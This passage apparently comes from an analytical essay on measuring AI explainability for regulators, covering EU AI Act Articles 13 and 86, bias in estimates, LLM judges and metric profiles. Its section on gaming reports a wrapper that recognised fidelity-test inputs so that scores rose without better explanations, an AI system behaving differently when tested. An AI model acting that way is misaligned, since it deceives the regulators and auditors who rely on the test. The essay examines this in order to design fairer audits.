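Explanations seem more useful for predicting a model's answers than for catching its mistakes. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions better when they could read its explanations. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points on a similar task in which other language models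 made the predictions. These gains are compatible with the mixed results for catching mistakes, because someone who can predict a model's next answer may still not know whether it is right.

### Biased opinions and mistaken decisions

The ratings in Palod and colleagues' experiment support Herman and others who distrust people's reactions to explanations. They are a good reason to stop judging explanations by people's opinions of them, but researchers can still run experiments with people. For example, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) separately records how often people follow a model, how often they are right and whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

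Evidence that explanations mislead people into making mistakes is a reason to keep people in the test. Suppose the bank gives its officers a new explanation and they begin to approve more of the network's wrongful refusals. A test that counts these approvals is not itself biased, even though the officers' decisions are biased towards the network, and it detects a harm that the bank needs to know about. A fidelity score would miss this harm, because an explanation can describe a bad decision accurately and still persuade an officer to go along with it.

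To justify replacing people altogether, defenders of a human-free definition need evidence that performance tests give the wrong result even when researchers score them against the model's real outputs or the true answers. The experiments provide some. Participants in the Airbnb study apparently relied on the displayed errors, highlighted words can reveal a model's answer, and the proportion of wrong labels can change whether heatmaps seem to help. But researchers can deal with all of these problems by adding a control group or changing the design. None of the experiments shows that an observer model would have better measured what people can do with an explanation.

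The results also depend on the participants, which is a harder problem. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, showing participants similar images helped them with ImageNet's varied categories but hurt them with dog breeds, probably because few of them knew much about dogs. A dog breeder might have benefited. A bank can deal with this by testing its own loan officers, but a regulator who wants one figure for every bank has to decide whose performance it should describe.

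## What an unbiased estimate for policymakers would require

The European Union's AI Act partly determines whose understanding matters. Its main obligations apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the bank bought its network from a software company, the company would be the "provider" under the Act and the bank the "deployer", and both would have to give explanations.

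### What the official texts ask for

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers such as the software company must design high-risk systems so that deployers such as the bank can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any foreseeable risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

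The bank, in turn, owes the applicant an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law contains an equivalent.

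Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

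The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so on a literal reading the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives only that later date for Annex III systems. An applicant refused a loan today may therefore be unable to use the right.

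Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. Providers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the Act, so a standard is the most likely place for an official interpretability measure. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) derives the requirements for such a measure from the draft Act. The measure should show how well an explanation lets someone assess the risks to people's rights, work for every kind of AI that the Act covers, and adapt to the different goals of providers, users and authorities. It should also be open to inspection and give reproducible results.

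They concluded that no existing type of measure clearly met all four requirements. Measures that use human participants could meet the first three, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce. Measures that treat an explanation as an account of causes, such as several fidelity scores, could be open and reproducible, but they don't cover goals that aren't about causes, and none yet worked for every kind of model. The approach that did best treats explaining as answering questions. The Degree of Explainability, which two of the paper's four authors devised, takes this approach. It doesn't test whether an explanation is true, and Article 13 requires correct instructions, so a regulator would still need a second test.

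Sovrano and colleagues' doubts about reproducibility apply mostly to opinions. When participants instead predict what a network will do, a statistician can calculate how much the result would vary with a different group of people. Automated scores also vary. In tests by van der Ben and colleagues, one score depended far more on the random choice of example texts than on the type of autoencoder.

Tests without human participants could still provide part of what policymakers need. A program can measure the accuracy figures that Article 13 requires, and a fidelity test can check whether the network used the "main elements" that the bank gives the applicant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats accuracy and meaningfulness as separate principles. A program can test accuracy, but whether an explanation is meaningful depends on the audience.

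Article 86 also entitles the applicant to know what role the system played in the procedure, which no analysis of the network could show. If loan officers overrule the network in a third of cases, it plays a smaller role than if they never do, even though its parameters are the same.

People have a right to an explanation so that they can act on it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) tells companies that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) argues that researchers tend to treat transparency as an end in itself, whereas the law treats it as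 a means to aims such as accountability. It also cites a warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that a company might be allowed to keep making poor decisions as long as it gives explanations, even if nobody can use them to contest anything.

### Bias and the estimand

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over repeated samples and the estimand:

$$\text{bias}(\hat{\theta}) = E[\hat{\theta}] - \theta$$

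Here *θ* is the quantity being estimated (the estimand), *θ̂* is the estimate and *E* stands for the average. In an election poll, *θ* is already defined, because officials will eventually count the votes. With interpretability, someone has to define *θ* before anyone can say whether an estimate is biased.

Suppose the bank's network has 1,000 units and the software company has written an explanation of each. The regulator counts a unit as understandable if engineers who read its explanation can correctly predict whether it will be active in at least eight out of ten applications. Nobody has tested every unit, but if the regulator did, 300 would pass, so the true share, *θ*, is 30%.

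The company publishes a showcase of 100 units, and 70 of them pass. Those results are genuine, but 70% is a biased estimate for the whole network. It is 40 percentage points too high because the company picked units it expected to impress people.

If the regulator instead tests 100 units chosen at random, the result will be 30% on average, so the estimate is unbiased. A single sample can still be wrong by chance. The usual measure of this is the standard error:

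$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

That is 4.6 percentage points, so about 95% of samples would give a figure between 21% and 39%. (The exact standard error is slightly smaller, 4.3 points, because the sample includes a tenth of all the units. The calculations below ignore this.)

To save money, the company offers an automated judge, a language model that reads the explanations and classifies each unit as understandable or not. It passes 90% of the units that really are understandable and 20% of the rest. Of the 1,000 units, 300 are understandable. The judge passes 270 of these and 140 of the other 700, so its estimate is 41%, which is 11 points too high. The judge has no personal stake in the result, and there is no sampling error because it examined every unit. The error comes from misclassified units, and it would be just as large in a network of a million units with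 the same proportions.

If the regulator knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the figure. Let *p* be the share of all units that the judge passes, *a* the share of understandable units that it passes, and *b* the share of other units that it passes. Then

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.41 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.30$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from a test that is sometimes wrong. To use it, they need to know how the test performs on people whose condition they have established another way. The regulator likewise needs units that engineers have already tested, so *a* and *b* must come from human results.

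Suppose the engineers test 200 random units to find them. Those 200 results are already an unbiased estimate of *θ*, with a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the regulator could stop there. The judge can make the estimate more precise. About 66% of the units it passes turn out to be understandable, as do about 5% of those it fails. Applying these shares to the judge's results for all 1,000 units gives

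$$0.41 \times 0.66 + 0.59 \times 0.05 \approx 0.30$$

with a standard error of about 2.5 points. To be that precise without the judge, the engineers would have to test about 350 units. The judge therefore saves some 150 tests, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the other 200 unnecessary.

The regulator would save much more if it could measure *a* and *b* once and use them for every network. Unfortunately, this can bring back the bias. Suppose 30% of the units in a rival company's network are also understandable, but its explanations are more fluent, and the judge passes 30% of the bad ones. The judge now passes 48% of all units, which the old error rates turn into

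$$\frac{0.48 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.40$$

The rival would appear ten points ahead even though the two networks are equal. The Machine Interpretability Score carries the same risk, because Zimmermann and colleagues scored 835 models with it but had human results for only nine.

The 30% is also only one of several true figures for this network. If loan officers took the test instead of engineers, perhaps only 120 units (12%) would pass. And if the 300 understandable units had little influence on the network's decisions, they might account for only 10% of the total influence. Testing a random sample of units on engineers gives an unbiased estimate of the 30%, but that estimate would on average be 18 points too high for the loan officers' figure and 20 points too high for the share of influence.

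The distillation score that Agarwal and colleagues propose for policymakers could also be statistically unbiased. A regulator could define the estimand as the average score with one published observer, dataset and training procedure, and estimate it by repeating the training. But neither Article 13 nor Article 86 is about that average, so an unbiased estimate of it wouldn't help anyone apply them.

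The test can also use people without introducing their prejudices, because the engineers make predictions rather than rate the network. An engineer who dislikes neural networks could lower the score only by predicting badly, and the regulator could detect this by giving some of the same units to someone else.

### The quarter of prompts that Anthropic could explain

AI developers occasionally publish how often their methods work. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that its attribution graphs had given its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to a model's answer and how they influenced each other.

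Reporting this figure was unusually candid, since a reader who saw only the successful graphs might have assumed that the method usually works. The figure is a share of prompts, so it does not mean that Anthropic understands a quarter of its model. A researcher can gain satisfying insight into one answer while most of the computation behind it remains unexplained.

The figure of a quarter may well be accurate for the prompts that Anthropic tried, but it isn't clear what else it estimates. It would be too high for the prompts people ordinarily send if the researchers chose prompts on which they expected the method to work, and too low if they preferred difficult and surprising ones. The researchers also decided themselves what counted as satisfying. Someone outside the company might set a higher standard, or might not understand the graphs.

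To get an unbiased estimate, Anthropic or a regulator could draw prompts at random from a defined source, such as a month of ordinary use. People who had not built the graphs could then use them to predict how the model's answer would change if someone altered the prompt or switched off a feature. If they succeeded on 25 of 100 prompts, the estimated success rate would be 25%, with a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points.

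Comparing two models this way would require larger samples. With 100 prompts for each model, the regulator couldn't distinguish 25% from 30%, because the difference would have to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant. Detecting a five-point difference would take more than 600 prompts per model. Somebody would have to produce and test a graph for each prompt, which may be why nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

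More recent figures may not be comparable with this one. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, a 2026 method that translates the activity in a middle layer of a language model into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, a range that covers 54% of the model's depth. This figure describes where in the model the lens gives readable results, while the earlier one is the share of prompts on which a different method succeeded. The two figures therefore don't show that researchers understand 54% of the model, or that understanding has doubled since March 2025. Even within that range, the lens shows only single tokens. If it shows "photo", a researcher can't tell whether the model is representing photographs or the first part of "photoperiodism".

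Researchers also publish the share of a layer's activity that they can reconstruct from the features they have found. Barez and colleagues define the unexplained part as

$$UV = \frac{E\left[\lVert h(x) - \hat{h}(x) \rVert^2\right]}{E\left[\lVert h(x) - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

where *h*(*x*) is the layer's real activity for an input *x*, *ĥ*(*x*) is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activity. If the features reconstruct the activity perfectly, *UV* is 0. If they do no better than always guessing the average, it is 1. A company with a *UV* of 0.1 could truthfully announce that its features explain 90% of the variance. Readers would probably take this to mean that the company understands 90% of what the layer does, but the calculation doesn't involve anyone understanding a single feature.

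### Gaming, and who does the testing

Once a score affects which system a bank can buy, providers have a reason to raise it, and they can do so without falsifying any measurement. The software company could draw 20 random samples of 100 units and publish the best result. Each sample gives an unbiased estimate, but the best of 20 will be about 39% on average, nine points above the true figure. The company could also try different settings for the program that identifies the units and publish the highest score. Barez and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity to such choices by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest results by their average. If three reasonable settings give 20%, 30% and 40%, the sensitivity is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and the highest result is ten points above the average.

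The company could also change what it counts. If it adds 500 units that are easy to explain and hardly affect any decision, 800 of 1,500 units will be understandable, and the score will rise from 30% to 53% even though the network is no easier to understand. Weighting each unit by its influence on the network's decisions would remove most of this increase, although someone would have to choose how to measure influence.

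A regulator can prevent some of this by publishing the test in advance and drawing the units only after the company has submitted its explanations and settings. The company wouldn't know which units would count, so it couldn't perfect 100 explanations and neglect the rest. The procedure would also be open to inspection, as Sovrano and colleagues want a measure to be. But it wouldn't stop a company from training its network to do well on the test. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, which recognised the inputs that a fidelity test uses, shows how far a score can rise without the explanations improving.

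Training for the test isn't always harmful, though. Suppose the regulator scores networks by how closely a tree with five questions can reproduce their decisions. A company could raise its score by training a network that nearly matches such a tree. Loan officers could then predict the network's decisions by following the tree, which is what the regulator wanted. If the observer is a large neural network instead of a tree, a company that trains for the score will end up with a model that large neural networks can imitate easily, which wouldn't help anyone at the bank.

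It also matters who runs the test. Gyevnar and colleagues found that the draft Act gave no guidance on how to certify that an algorithm is transparent, which left room for providers to regulate themselves. Some AI systems need an assessment by an outside body before they go on the market. But the Omnibus lists the systems that such bodies may assess, and the only ones it includes from Annex III are biometric systems. The software company would therefore assess its own loan network.

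The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, will have stronger powers over some other systems, such as AI built into very large online platforms. The Omnibus lets it order companies to give it access to these systems and explain them. It can appoint independent experts and auditors to help, and companies that give it misleading information can be fined. These powers would help with the test described above, because an independent auditor could draw the sample and recruit the participants.

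Independent participants may still be the wrong ones. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation can be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in the field where the model is used, or the reverse. For the bank's network, 30% is the right answer if the regulator wants to know what engineers understand. But if it wants to know what loan officers understand and tests engineers because they are easier to recruit, the same 30% has a bias of 18 points. An automated judge trained on the engineers' results would repeat the error for every network it scored.

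### One number or a profile of several

Barez and colleagues recommend scoring an interpretability method on five dimensions and reporting every score, not only the favourable ones. The table gives invented results for the proposed explanation that a certain group of units makes the bank's network refuse people who have missed more than two payments.

| Dimension | What researchers test | Invented result |
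|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether changing a component affects the output as much as the explanation predicts | Correlation of 0.8 |
| Completeness | How much of the network's activity or behaviour the explanation covers | 75% of the variance |
| Stability | Whether the analysis gives the same result with another random starting point or setting | Similarity of 0.6 |
| Causal validity | Whether the behaviour depends on the components that the explanation identifies | Necessity of 0.6, sufficiency of 0.8 |
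| Human interpretability | Whether people predict the network better, or correct its errors more often, with the explanation | Gain of 0.05 |

Necessity and sufficiency are calculated from ratios. Suppose the network normally refuses 90% of people who have missed more than two payments. With the identified units switched off, it refuses 36% of them, so necessity is 1 − 0.36/0.90, or 0.6. With every other unit replaced by a fixed reference value, it refuses 72%, so sufficiency is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. Barez and colleagues would repeat both tests on random groups of units of the same size. If switching off a random group also reduced refusals to 36%, the identified units would be no more necessary than randomly chosen ones. They would also check that the identified units do not affect unrelated behaviour.

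Only the fifth dimension needs human participants, so a measure that doesn't involve people could contribute to the other four. The fifth is still necessary because the explanation in the table does fairly well on everything a program can test but improves people's predictions by only five percentage points. The unweighted average of all five scores, taking 0.7 for causal validity, is 0.58, and an official who saw only that average wouldn't know how little the explanation helped people.

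People can also disagree about what an explanation means, which an average of their scores would hide. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two officers read the same explanations and give the same account of them 80% of the time, but would agree 50% of the time by guessing, *κ* is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A bank would want to know *κ* before relying on officers to give applicants consistent reasons.

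A profile is harder to use than a single number. Barez and colleagues concede that their metrics are not the only correct ones, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions could be too expensive for large studies. They also note that a method may do well on one task and badly on another. The dimensions don't mean the same thing for every method, so an official could not simply compare profiles from two different methods line by line. For features from a sparse autoencoder, for example, Barez and colleagues would check whether people and models describe a feature consistently, while for a circuit, a group of components that work together, they would look at descriptions of the whole circuit.

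Even so, a profile suits the people who audit a network or try to improve it, because it shows what is wrong with an explanation. If the causal score is low, the network needs a better analysis. If the human score is low, the explanation needs a clearer presentation or the network needs to be simpler. Someone deciding whether a system may go on the market needs a yes or a no, so a single number can be better for them, provided it measures one thing that the law requires.

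For Article 86, that could be whether explanations help people find mistakes they could challenge. In a hypothetical trial, a regulator gives each of 200 volunteers the file of a refused applicant. Every file contains one error that caused the refusal, such as a payment recorded as missed when the applicant had made it. Half the volunteers also receive the bank's explanation. If 60% of them find the error, compared with 20% of the others, the explanation has raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 52. Barez and colleagues define a similar measure, debugging utility, as how much an explanation changes the chance that someone fixes a model's error.

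The regulator would have to include some files without errors, because an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would otherwise do well. It would also need to check fidelity separately, in case the explanation led people to the errors while misdescribing the network. But the estimand is clear, the volunteers' opinions of the explanation don't affect the result, and an official could use the figure to compare two providers without knowing what a unit is. The figure would apply only to loan decisions, so a regulator that wanted to compare hospital systems would need different files and errors, and probably different volunteers.
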